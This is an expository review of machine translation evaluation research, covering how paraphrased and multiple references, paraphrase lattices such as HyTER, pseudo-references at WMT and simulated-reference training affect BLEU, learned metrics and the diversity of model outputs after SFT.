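*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) compared several kinds of reference using the 22 English–German systems submitted to WMT in 2019. The test set of 1,997 sentences already had one reference translation. The researchers commissioned a second from ten professional linguists, then asked other linguists to paraphrase both. In a trial with 100 sentences, the paraphrases stayed close to the original wording and hardly affected the scores. The researchers therefore asked in the final instructions for as much change as possible without altering the meaning, and suggested using synonyms, a different starting point and a different sentence structure.

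For each set of references, they ranked the 22 systems by BLEU and compared that ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. They also had people rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately each set of references conveyed the source.

| References given to BLEU | Kendall's tau | Accuracy rating |
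|---|---|---|
| Standard WMT translation | 0.72 | 85.3 |
| Additional translation | 0.76 | 86.7 |
| Paraphrase of the standard translation | 0.79 | 81.8 |
| Paraphrase of the additional translation | 0.77 | 80.8 |
| Both translations together | 0.75 | |
| Both paraphrases together | 0.79 | |
| All four together | 0.75 | |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 0.79 | 95.3 |

A single paraphrased reference did better than all four references together. It also did as well as a set made from the best-rated version of each sentence, although raters considered the paraphrases slightly less accurate than ordinary translations. The differences are modest, since the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU ordered about eight more of the 231 pairs of the 22 systems correctly.

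The effect was clearer among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's system first. BLEU ranked it sixth of the top seven with the standard reference and first with the paraphrase. On the 2018 English–German test set, paraphrasing the standard reference raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

Freitag and colleagues attribute these results to *translationese*, the traces a source language leaves in a translation. Translators often keep the original word order even when a native writer would have built the sentence differently. For a headline about church bells falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle, the standard German reference follows the English order, while one paraphrase begins with the churches' problems and ends with the bells. A system that writes more natural German will share fewer n-grams with the standard reference than one that translates phrase by phrase, and so will score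 lower.

To check this, the researchers tested three systems that differed in how natural their German was. The first was trained only on existing translations. The second added a post-editing model that made the output more natural. The third used back-translation, which adds training pairs made by machine-translating German text into English. Human raters scored them 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. BLEU with the standard reference gave 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which ranked the worst system first. With the paraphrased reference, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matched the raters' order, though the scores were very close together. A developer who relied on the standard reference would have rejected two methods that improved the translations.

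A second reference translation adds little when it shares the style of the first. It may supply some new synonyms, but output that departs from the source's word order will still have few matches. Adding paraphrases doesn't solve this either, because BLEU uses each n-gram's highest count in any single reference. The paraphrases match few n-grams, and most of these also occur in the standard translations. The longest matches with the standard reference were mainly stock phrases such as ", sagte er ." (", he said."), which matched 28 times in the output of Facebook's system. Those matches still earn full credit when all four references are pooled.

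### Several references help more when scoring single sentences

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a small English–Czech dataset with four human translations of each source sentence: two from ordinary translation agencies, one from a more expensive agency and one from academic specialists in translation. They tested whether metrics could identify the better of two translations of the same sentence, not whether they could rank whole systems, and used only pairs to which people had given clearly different ratings.

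They scored each output against each reference separately and then took the average or the maximum, whereas multi-reference BLEU combines the n-grams. Averaged over six metrics, tau was 0.154 with the best single reference, 0.166 with the average over all four references, and 0.165 with the maximum. When they drew references at random from a larger pool that included edited versions, results improved up to about seven references and hardly changed after that.

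Even the higher figure, a tau of 0.166, is weak. Ignoring ties, it means the metrics scored the better translation higher about 58% of the time, compared with just under 58% for the best single reference. The gains came mainly from metrics that compare strings of text. BLEU rose from 0.109 to 0.134, and chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, rose from 0.128 to 0.147. The three learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, gained at most 0.008.

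The choice of references mattered as well as the number. Averaging over two references, one from an ordinary agency and the one from the more expensive agency, gave the same 0.166 as averaging over all four. The specialists' translations were the best by human standards but not the best references, because the specialists had often restructured sentences to avoid translationese. This seems to contradict Freitag and colleagues, who found that restructuring helped. Zouhar and Bojar suggest that natural Czech references were harder to match because the systems they tested still wrote translationese. They add that such references may become more useful as systems become more fluent.

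In one example, they scored a single machine translation of a headline about three Scottish students against 13 good Czech references. Its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the reference. Its score on COMET, a learned metric with a different scale, ranged from 78 to 131.

### How the two kinds of test can disagree

A score depends partly on chance, because one translator happened to write "an hour" and not "sixty minutes". It may also have a consistent bias towards one style. Suppose chance moves the score of a single sentence by about 20 points, and a shared style adds 3 points to every output of a system that writes translationese. These numbers are invented. If the chance effects are independent, their typical size in an average over $n$ sentences with $k$ references each is

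$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

Using four references instead of one reduces the random error in a single sentence's score from 20 points to 10. For a test set of 2,000 sentences, the error is only 0.45 points with one reference and 0.22 with four. If all the references have the same style, the 3-point bias stays the same in both cases. More references of the same kind can therefore make comparisons of single sentences noticeably more reliable, but they do almost nothing for the ranking of systems.

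Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier result that fits this account. For BLEU, one reference for each of 3,000 sentences was about as useful as six or seven references for each of 100 to 200 sentences. Their own dataset was too small to rank systems, so it can't show whether the gain they found would hold for system rankings. The two studies also used different languages and different ways of combining references, which may explain part of the disagreement.

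### Automatic paraphrases and scoring by a paraphrasing model

Human paraphrases are expensive, and a sentence may have billions of acceptable translations, as the HyTER project suggested. Bawden, Zhang and colleagues tried to cover more of them automatically in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020). They trained models to paraphrase English sentences and added up to 20 paraphrases of each reference for all the translations into English at WMT 2019.

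Adding paraphrases as extra references usually improved BLEU's correlation with human ratings, but only slightly. For ratings of whole systems, the best method raised the average correlation by 0.025, while the best metrics submitted to WMT that year exceeded single-reference BLEU by 0.079. For single sentences, the corresponding gains were 0.017 and 0.117. Using more than five paraphrases brought no further improvement. More varied paraphrases generally helped more, even when they were less faithful. For example, random sampling produced the most varied automatic paraphrases and the lowest accuracy ratings, yet it gave the largest average gain for single sentences.

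Better paraphrases didn't remove the difficulty. Two native speakers wrote five paraphrases for each of 500 references, trying to make them as different as possible. With these, BLEU corrected 8.3% of its comparisons between two translations of a sentence but reversed 6.5% that it had previously got right. Bad translations can also match n-grams in the added references, and BLEU doesn't check whether the matching n-grams belong together. For example, the ungrammatical "Snow delayed the train arrived an hour late" scores 0.55 against the first train reference alone. With both references it scores 0.95, above the correct translation's 0.71, because its first half matches one reference and its second half matches the other.

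Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, scored translations without listing paraphrases. They trained one translation model on 39 languages and then had it "translate" within a single language, for instance from Czech to Czech. Their metric, Prism, computes the model's average log-probability per token for the output given the reference and for the reference given the output, then takes the mean of the two.

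The Prism paper gives an example with the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid". In the reference-to-output direction, the correct paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" has an average log-probability of $-0.57$, higher than the $-1.06$ for a copy of the reference that replaces Madrid with Berlin. Sentence-level BLEU ranks them in the wrong order, giving the paraphrase 41 and the Berlin sentence 78. On the WMT 2019 sentence-level tests, Prism matched or beat every earlier metric in every language pair except those with Gujarati, which its training data did not include.

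Prism can also compare an output directly with the source text. This worked significantly less well than using a reference in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair in which Prism's own model translated better than the competing systems. Thompson and Post conclude that a reference is useful when the systems being tested translate better than the model that scores them. Prism's model needed only one reference because it had already learned which wordings are interchangeable.

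### What current translation metrics use

The 2025 WMT evaluation task provided one professional reference per segment for 14 of its 16 language pairs, and the organisers calculated BLEU with that single reference. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the best metrics for ranking systems were large language models prompted to grade translations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 without seeing a reference, compared with 0.770 for BLEU, on soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a metric agrees with people about which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is.

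The metrics ranked differently on single segments, many of which were as long as a paragraph. The three best were YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which use embeddings, and chrF, all of which compare outputs with the reference. They reached accuracies of 0.553 to 0.558, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.489. The organisers had no firm explanation, but they mentioned the unusually difficult texts, the length of the segments and the wider range of languages.

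A reference still helped learned metrics. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes three versions of Google's metric that differed only in whether their training examples contained the source, the reference or both. In Lavie and colleagues' results, the reference-only version scored 0.727 for systems and 0.539 for segments, while the source-only version scored 0.681 and 0.524. A grader built on OpenAI's o3 improved from 0.499 to 0.549 on segments when it also received a reference.

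How much a reference helps depends on its quality. BLEU's agreement with human judgments was 0.151 higher in the five language pairs where people ranked the human reference above every system than in the three where the reference ranked low. For the learned metric COMET-22, the difference was only 0.043. The two groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference.

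Poor references are a growing problem because machine translations are now better than many human ones. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that the human reference did not rank first in any of three language pairs in the 2024 WMT evaluations that marked individual errors. Across nine language pairs from 2022 to 2024, the share of reference segments with at least one error ranged from 19% to 87%. When they replaced names in the references with other names, metrics reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 possible pairings of nine systems.

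For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) made references optional and obtained them by editing machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how such pseudo-references were built for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Seven models translated each document under different prompts, producing up to 26 candidates, and three reference-free metrics helped choose one. A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 documents selected by the first method as being in the wrong language. Most of these were fluent, such as Russian text where the task required Kazakh, and the metrics had not detected the mistake. A penalty based on the language identifier eliminated these cases, but in some language pairs the selected references still scored up to 17 points below the strongest systems on a 100-point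 human rating.

The WMT (2026) test file format allows only one reference per segment, labelled as human, post-edited or automatic, so recent WMT evaluations have not relied on multiple references. Extra references still improve string-based metrics on single sentences, but they help learned metrics much less.

### A fair ranking does not make a trained system varied

These studies compare existing translations, usually one per source text from each system, and don't test what the system would write on a second attempt. Suppose one system always translates the German sentence as "Snow delayed the train by sixty minutes", while another alternates between that and "The train arrived an hour late because of the snow". If both sentences are references, BLEU gives both systems a perfect score every time.

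Developers also can't rely on agreement with human ratings to decide how to combine references in a training reward. Zouhar and Bojar found almost no difference between taking the average and the maximum. But as rewards, the average favours the consensus answer, while the maximum allows variety without encouraging it. Prism's model has a similar limitation. For the sentence about Jason, it gives an exact copy of the reference an average log-probability of $-0.13$, compared with $-0.57$ for the correct paraphrase. The metric ranks the paraphrase above a mistranslation, but a system trained to maximise its score would still do best by copying the reference.

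## Can all the acceptable answers be written down in a paraphrase lattice?

A handful of reference translations leaves out most of what competent translators might write, and BLEU can give a high score to nonsense made from pieces of two references. A paraphrase lattice addresses both problems. It is a network of interchangeable phrases in which every complete path is an acceptable sentence, so an output counts as correct only if it matches a complete path.

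The train sentence gives a small example:

| Subject | Verb | Delay | | Cause | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train | arrived / got in | an hour / one hour / sixty minutes | late | because of / due to / owing to | the snow |

A path takes one entry from each column, so the row contains 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 sentences. A separate branch that starts with the cause ("Owing to the snow, the train got in one hour late") adds another 18. A branch for "Snow delayed the train by", followed by any of the three delays, adds three more, for a total of 39. Because the numbers of choices along a path multiply, twelve choices among six phrases each would produce $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion sentences, from 72 phrases.

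Two branches can share a point only if every path into it fits every path out of it. Merging the branches above at "the train" would add the path "Snow delayed the train arrived an hour late because of the snow". Merging too freely fills the lattice with such sentences, while merging too little stops the choices from multiplying.

### Lattices from existing texts

Pang, Knight and Marcu (2003), in *Syntax-based Alignment of Multiple Translations*, built lattices from Chinese news sentences that 11 agencies had each translated into English. A parser splits every translation into grammatical parts, such as subject and predicate. When two translations split in the same way, the algorithm treats the matching parts as paraphrases and repeats the comparison inside them. For example, it matches "12 persons were killed" with "twelve people died" by pairing "12" with "twelve", "persons" with "people"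 and "were killed" with "died". A keyword check blocks false matches. The algorithm does not merge "People were killed in this battle" with "this battle killed people", although both have a subject and a predicate, because "battle" is in the predicate of the first and the subject of the second.

One group of 11 translations yielded 49 sentences. Groups whose translations averaged 20 to 30 words yielded about 29,000 on average. An older method, which aligned the translations word by word, produced many more broken paths than the parsing method, including one that contains "took at least 12 people lost their people died in the fighting". To count such errors, Pang and colleagues looked for words that no translator had used twice in a sentence. On average, such a word appeared twice in 3% of the word-aligned paths that contained it, compared with 0.35% for the parsing method.

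They also held out one translation at a time and counted the word edits needed to turn it into the nearest sentence in a lattice built from the other ten. The nearest lattice sentence was only 0.91 edits closer than the nearest of the ten translations. In a related test, adding real translations helped far more than recombining them. Going from one translation to ten brought the nearest match about 4.7 edits closer, and recombining the ten in a lattice brought it closer by another 0.9.

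Barzilay and Lee (2003), in *Learning to Paraphrase*, learned paraphrases without parallel translations. They took articles on violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories from two news agencies, grouped similar sentences within each agency's articles and aligned each group into a lattice. The algorithm put an empty slot wherever the sentences varied widely, such as in the place or the number of victims. It then paired lattices from the two agencies if their slots tended to have the same contents in articles about the same event. It could therefore learn that "X bombed Y" means the same as "Y was bombed by X". Two judges accepted 81% and 78% of the resulting paraphrases, but the system found a match for only 59 of 484 new sentences.

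### How HyTER works

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had people write the lattices by hand. For the Spanish *primer ministro*, an annotator types "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government", and the software stores these on a card. The annotator then combines cards into larger ones until one card covers the whole sentence. For example, the cards for "prime minister" and "Italian" are combined into a card that offers both "the Italian prime minister" and "the prime minister of Italy", with every alternative on the smaller cards available inside it.

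The next step combines the networks from several annotators. A simple union keeps every path from each network but creates no new ones. Dreyer and Marcu also merged the networks phrase by phrase, using the software's record of which source words each card translates. Two cards merge if they cover the same source words and share at least one wording. In their example, this adds "the approval level was practically zero", which neither annotator's network contained.

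To score an output $x$, the program looks for the accepted sentence that needs the fewest edits:

$$\mathrm{uhyter}(x,Y)=\min_{x'\in\Pi_x,\;y\in Y}\; d(x,x')+\mathrm{LS}(x',y).$$

$Y$ is the set of sentences in the network. $\Pi_x$ contains versions of the output with some words moved a short distance, and $d$ is the number of moves. LS is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into another. The final score is the result divided by the length of the closest accepted sentence, and 0 is perfect.

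The program solves a shortest-path problem, so it doesn't have to list billions of sentences. Each edit adds a penalty, and the search expands only the parts of the network that might lie on the path with the lowest total penalty. On the merged networks, the search took 0.285 seconds per sentence without moves and eight seconds when words could move within a window of five. Allowing moves didn't consistently help, since the networks already contained most of the alternative word orders.

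With two references, BLEU gave the ungrammatical sentence "Snow delayed the train arrived an hour late" a score of 0.95. The closest sentence in the 39-sentence lattice is "Snow delayed the train by an hour", which can be reached in two edits by replacing "arrived" with "by" and deleting "late". Dividing the two edits by the lattice sentence's seven words gives a score of 0.29, while all 39 correct sentences score 0.

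### Billions of sentences, with gaps

Dreyer and Marcu used 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. Native speakers of Arabic or Chinese worked from the original and took about two hours per sentence. Native English speakers worked from a good existing translation and took two and a half hours, but built much larger networks. One Chinese speaker's networks had a median of 100,000 paths, while those of an English speaker who could also consult three other translations had a median of 7.8 billion. After phrase-by-phrase merging, the medians were $2.1\times10^{11}$ paths for the Arabic sentences and $8.5\times10^{11}$ for the Chinese ones.

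They then tested how clearly each metric separated human translations from the output of five machine translation systems. All scores below run from 0 (perfect) to 100, and TERp is another metric based on edits:

| Metric | Human, from Arabic | Machine, from Arabic | Machine ÷ human, Arabic | Machine ÷ human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, three references | 41.5 | 57.4 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| TERp, three references | 27.1 | 39.5 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
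| HyTER, merged networks | 17.9 | 34.4 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| Human ratings | 5.3 | 50.4 | 9.57 | 11.12 |

HyTER came closer to the human raters than the other automatic metrics did, but the gap was still large. It was also the only automatic metric tested that ranked the five Chinese–English systems in the same order as people did.

HyTER's advantage was less clear on single sentences, where the test was how well a metric predicted the amount of correction a human editor had made to a machine translation. For Chinese, HyTER's correlation was 0.67 and BLEU's with four references was 0.61. For Arabic, BLEU was slightly ahead, at 0.68 to 0.65. Over sets of 64 sentences, every metric reached at least 0.95, even with a single reference. Four ordinary translations therefore provided much of the benefit of a network with hundreds of billions of paths.

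The networks also failed to contain what other translators wrote. On average, an independent human translation differed from the closest path by 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. For a 24-word sentence, that is four or five edits for Arabic and about eight for Chinese. Dreyer and Marcu called this "somewhat disappointing". About half of the edits arose because the networks left out optional words such as "the" and "of", obvious equivalents such as "this" for "that", or variant spellings. Dreyer and Marcu expected software to fix most of these omissions. The other edits included words that are interchangeable only in a particular context, such as "with" and "and".

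Combining the options at each point of choice makes a lattice large, but it also compounds any gaps, so the lattice is hard to complete. Suppose a sentence has 12 points of choice, and at each one the lattice includes the phrases that 95% of translators would use. If the choices are independent, the lattice will contain the whole sentence for only $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of translators. At 90% per choice, the figure is 28%. The number of paths doesn't measure this coverage, because a missing "the" can exclude a translation from a lattice of any size.

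More annotators may not supply the missing sentences. Adding a third annotator's network changed the distances by no more than 1%. Dreyer and Marcu concluded that two or three people per sentence are enough, but the same result suggests that a fourth or fifth would find few of the sentences still missing. They also estimate that each sentence takes 4 to 7.5 hours, so lattices for a training set of a million sentences would take at least four million hours.

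The lattices contained few serious errors. Three English speakers judged 1,836 paths, the ones closest to a human or machine translation. Under a lenient standard that required only one speaker's approval, 90% of the paths were grammatical, and 96% were either grammatical or only slightly odd.

### Automatic lattices

Apidianaki, Wisniewski and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation*, replaced the annotators with a large database of paraphrases. For each content word in a reference, their program looks up possible substitutes and uses word embeddings to check how similar each one is to the original word and to its neighbours. All the substitutes that pass go into the lattice. The table compares the three kinds of lattice on Dreyer and Marcu's sentences. The correlations are again with the amount of human correction, although they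 use ranks this time:

| Lattice | Median paths, Arabic | Correlation | Median paths, Chinese | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 9.5 million | 0.667 | 7.8 billion | 0.672 |
| All substitutes | $1.8\times10^{27}$ | 0.673 | $8.5\times10^{27}$ | 0.616 |
| Filtered substitutes | 10,803 | 0.671 | $3.3\times10^{20}$ | 0.605 |

For Arabic, about 11,000 paths did as well as $10^{27}$ paths. For Chinese, the handmade lattices were better than automatic ones with far more paths. Sentence-level BLEU reached only 0.56 in both languages.

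On WMT data from 2016, the automatic version ranked between sixth and tenth of 15 metrics, depending on the language pair. Apidianaki and colleagues attribute this to noisier human ratings and better translation systems. The newer neural systems chose the wrong word less often, so a metric that only adds alternatives for single words was less useful. The lattice can also accept sentences that change the meaning. In their own example, it accepts "Matt Damon underestimates richness in cinematography" for the reference "Matt Damon downplays diversity in filmmaking".

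A varied set of references can still miss the right sentences. Bawden and colleagues also generated paraphrases that had to include wording that most of the better translation systems used but the reference lacked. These were less than half as varied as randomly sampled paraphrases, yet they improved BLEU's agreement with human ratings more. The method can't replace ordinary references, since it needs the outputs of good systems in advance.

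### Lattices as training data

HyTER's score, if used as a training reward, would be a form of best-match scoring and have the same limits. Developers can instead draw sentences from a lattice and use them as ordinary training examples.

Zheng, Ma and Huang (2018), in *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation*, built paraphrase lattices for Chinese–English translation and image captioning. They first tried merging identical words. From the captions "Two elephants in an enclosure next to a brick building" and "Two elephants try to fit through a small entry", this produced "Two elephants try to a small entry", because both captions contain "to". They then used a language model to represent each word in its context and merged only words with similar representations. This method keeps the two uses of "to" separate and can also merge synonyms.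 Three translations of a sentence about Indonesia gave 33 sentences with the first method and 213 with the second.

| Training references | Translation, BLEU | Captions, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| First human reference only | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| One human reference at random in each pass | | 28.7 |
| All human references (four or five) | 35.2 | 30.9 |
| Human and lattice references (50 or 20) | 36.0 | 31.8 |

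The paper reports gains of 1.5 BLEU for translation, measured from the first row, and 3.1 for captions, measured from the second. About 0.8 of each gain came from the lattices, and the rest came from using all the human references. Part of the caption gain may also come from longer training, because a pass with all five captions contains five times as many examples as a pass with one.

Zheng and colleagues selected sentences in a way that limited the variety of their training data. When a lattice produced too many, they kept those with the highest BLEU scores against the human references, which add the least variety. For one image with 73,724 generated captions, the top 50 all scored above 97 out of 100, while two captions that scored 0 still described the picture correctly. Choosing paths at random would avoid this bias but create another, because a lattice defines which sentences are acceptable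 but not how often a model should produce each one. In the train lattice, 3 of the 39 paths begin with "Snow delayed", and that share depends only on how many synonyms someone entered for the other phrases.

### Simulated references

Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, avoided building a lattice at all. They used a paraphrasing model, which gives a probability to every possible next word of a paraphrase. Each time a training example comes up, the method samples a new paraphrase $y'$ of the reference $y$. At each position $i$, it trains the translation model to match the paraphraser's whole distribution over the next word:

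$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\sum_{v} p_{\text{para}}(v\mid y,\,y'_{<i})\,\log q(v\mid x,\,y'_{<i}).$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $x$ is the source sentence and $q$ is the translation model's probability. Ordinary training is the special case where $p_{\text{para}}$ puts all its weight on the next word of the reference. Khayrallah and colleagues used the new loss half the time and the ordinary loss the other half.

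On 12 small datasets, translation into English improved by 1.2 to 7.0 BLEU. The largest gain was for Indonesian, where the score rose from 5.3 to 12.3 with 8,000 training sentences. Adding one fixed paraphrase per reference was less effective and lowered the score on two of the datasets. The gain shrank as the training data grew. For Bengali, it was 3.7 BLEU with 25,000 sentences, 0.8 with 100,000 and an insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. A larger dataset is likely to contain similar sentences that people have translated differently, so a model can learn the alternatives without simulated paraphrases.

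Exposure to many wordings may not fully explain the gains. The paraphraser was trained on more than 50 million sentence pairs, so it also passed on general knowledge of English to models trained on very little English. Back-translation brought comparable gains on many of the datasets, although it adds no alternative translations of the same sentence.

By the argument about log-likelihood, a model trained on this loss also moves towards the paraphraser's habits. If the paraphraser rarely begins with the cause of the delay, the translation model will rarely do so either, however often human translators do. Neither Khayrallah and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured how much repeated outputs for the same input varied, so their results show that translations and captions improved, but not whether they became more varied.

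### Paraphrases from large language models

Large language models can now write alternative references at little cost, but as training data these have been disappointing. Wu, Wieting and Smith (2024), in *Learning from Many Voices*, studied novels that several people had translated into English. They trained models on one human translation per paragraph, on several, or on one plus paraphrases of it by a language model. These are the BLEU scores for mT5, one of the three models they trained:

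| Training references | From French | From Russian |
|---|---|---|
| One human translation | 41.4 | 31.9 |
| Several human translations | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| One human translation plus paraphrases | 40.2 to 42.0 | 18.9 to 23.2 |

The ranges cover three paraphrasing models. Professional translators compared outputs of the French–English systems and preferred the system trained on several human translations in 50% of cases and the one trained with paraphrases in 32%. But using more human references lowered the French score of Gemma, another of the trained models, from 28.8 to 26.8.

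In sign language translation, *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026) likewise found no measurable benefit from training on paraphrases written by language models, but using them as extra references for evaluation improved agreement with human judges.

*LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) also uses multiple references for evaluation. A language model lists acceptable ways to divide a sentence into phrases when speaking. With one reference, the automatic check rejected too many divisions that people accepted. With the longer list, its acceptance rate came within about 7 percentage points of the human rate on average. The acceptable answers to this task are unusually easy to list, because the words are fixed and the only choice is whether to put a break between each word and the next. A ten-word sentence has nine possible places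 for a break, so it has at most $2^9=512$ answers.

### Why the meaning has to be fixed

Lattices work for translation because the source sentence fixes what every answer has to convey. The choice between "an hour" and "sixty minutes" doesn't affect the choice between "because of" and "owing to", so annotators can list the options for each phrase separately and the lattice combines them.

The choices in a story depend on one another. If the lighthouse keeper drowns in the second paragraph, he can't describe his rescue in the fifth. A story where he drowns and one where he is rescued may share many words, but merging them at those words would produce contradictions, so each plot needs its own branch. A lattice can encode two billion translations with 72 phrases, but it can't combine 72 plots into new ones and can only vary the wording of each. The same is true of advice. One good answer to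 "Should I take the job?" may recommend accepting and another waiting, and swapping synonyms can't turn one into the other.

Literary translation is already a borderline case. Wu and colleagues grouped paragraphs by how similar in meaning their human translations were. With equal amounts of training data, mT5 scored 35.0 BLEU on French when trained on the most similar translations and 19.5 when trained on the least similar. They recommend removing the least similar group, which contains misaligned paragraphs but also some that the translators interpreted differently. Removing it therefore improves the average translation partly by discarding real disagreement about what the text means.

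*SMRT Chatbots* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) applied simulated references to conversation and explained why they can't cover every acceptable reply. In translation, every paraphrase of a reference is acceptable, and every acceptable answer is roughly a paraphrase of the reference. In conversation, paraphrases of the reference are still acceptable, but so are replies that mean something different. In one training example, the remark "Study, study, study. I want to learn a lot" has the reply "You are going to take courses?" The reply "Don't forget to sleep" would also be acceptable, but it isn't a paraphrase of the original reply.

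The method still helped. People preferred its replies 44% of the time and the ordinary model's 36% of the time, with the rest tied. Across the test conversations, the share of three-word sequences that were distinct rose from 20% to 32%, still well below the 73% in the human replies.

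## What happened when systems were trained to match references?

In theory, SFT on a fair sample of people's answers makes a model about as varied as people are, while a reward for similarity to a reference pushes it towards a single consensus answer. Skobelev and colleagues tested the prediction about SFT on opinion surveys and programming problems, where many people have answered the same prompt. Researchers have used similarity rewards since the 2010s, first in translation and image captioning, but they usually measured quality and only sometimes variety.

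### SFT with limited data

SFT reaches the target distribution only with unlimited data. To see what happens with less, imagine running the same training many times, each time with a new random sample of references. Let $p$ be the target distribution, $q$ the model's distribution after one run, and $b$ the average of $q$ over all runs minus $p$. Skobelev and colleagues call the model's collision probability minus the target's the *collision gap*, and show that its average over runs is

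$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b.$$

Here $C$ is the collision probability. The variance sums how much each answer's probability differs between runs, and $\|b\|^2$ sums the squares of the average errors. Neither can be negative, so both make the outputs narrower than the target. The alignment term, $2\,p\cdot b$, is positive if the model on average gives the common answers too much probability, and negative if it gives them too little.

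In the example where people give A, B and C in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the target's collision probability is 0.38. Three simple models give these results:

| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Gap | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the one reference it was trained on | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 2.63 |
| Always gives A | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 2.63 |
| Spreads evenly over ten answers, including A, B and C | 0 | 0.28 | −0.56 | −0.28 | 0.26 |

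When a model learns to repeat its one reference, half of the training runs produce a model that always gives A, 30% produce one that always gives B, and 20% produce one that always gives C. Averaged across runs, the answers appear in the right proportions, but each model's outputs have no variety.

Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs. That is true of the sum of the three terms, but only the alignment term can offset the other two, and only when the model gives the common answers too little probability. The researchers also trained small networks on two artificial languages with known exact probabilities, using 100 networks at each of 100 dataset sizes. Networks that started from random weights produced outputs that were too varied with the smallest datasets and too narrow with most larger ones. Networks that started with a preference for a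 few common tokens had an average collision ratio of about 4.5 after training on 500 sequences, mainly because the runs differed from one another.

The gap has to shrink as the model approaches the target, since

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The KL term is again the expected SFT loss in excess of its minimum. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to pairs of independent answers, whose KL divergence is twice that of a single answer. This limits how far the probability of a collision can differ between model and target. For the model that gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the single-answer divergence is 0.65 and the bound is 0.81, while the actual gap is 0.28. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the divergence would have to be at most 0.01.

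Such a small divergence is realistic for a multiple-choice question but not for a long text, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a 300-token answer has an excess loss of only 0.01 per token, the total is 3 and the bound is 1.7, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The case for SFT on long answers therefore depends on experiments.

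### SFT on surveys and code

For the survey experiment, Skobelev and colleagues used the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. The researchers compared how often two answers from the model would agree with how often two people from that group agreed. They tuned four small models that already followed instructions. The table gives the range of median collision ratios across the three surveys:

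| Model | Before SFT | Highest at any dataset size | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

Three of the models started with much too little variety, and SFT corrected this. Qwen3.5 2B started with about the right amount, lost half of it when trained on a small part of the General Social Survey data, and regained it with more of the data. When the researchers stopped each run at its best point, about 3,000 answers were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level.

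A model can have a ratio of 1 without matching the target, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to make the two distributions equal. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before SFT and between 0.06 and 0.11 after SFT on all the data. The final median was higher, between 0.19 and 0.28, when they compared the models with people whose answers they had kept out of both training and validation, but some of those comparisons used as few as five answers, so chance accounts for part of the difference.

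For code, the target was the set of Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests and that had passed the tests. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. Because two programs rarely match exactly, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree, which represents its structure without comments or variable names, into the other's. Before SFT, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were too varied and both Gemma models too narrow, and training on more human programs moved all four ratios towards 1. The human programs were all correct, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so errors may account for some of the Qwen models' extra variety.

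These results depend on the tuning data coming from the same distribution as the target. That was true of the surveys and the code dataset, but the answers used to tune chat models often come from other models. People wrote only 45% of the references in the pool of 50,000 prompts that Chang and colleagues used for their BLEU experiments. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). More references like these would bring a model's variety closer to GPT-4o-mini's rather than people's. SFT can therefore narrow outputs in practice. Some models in Olmo 3, an open family of language models, lost more variety during SFT than at any later stage.

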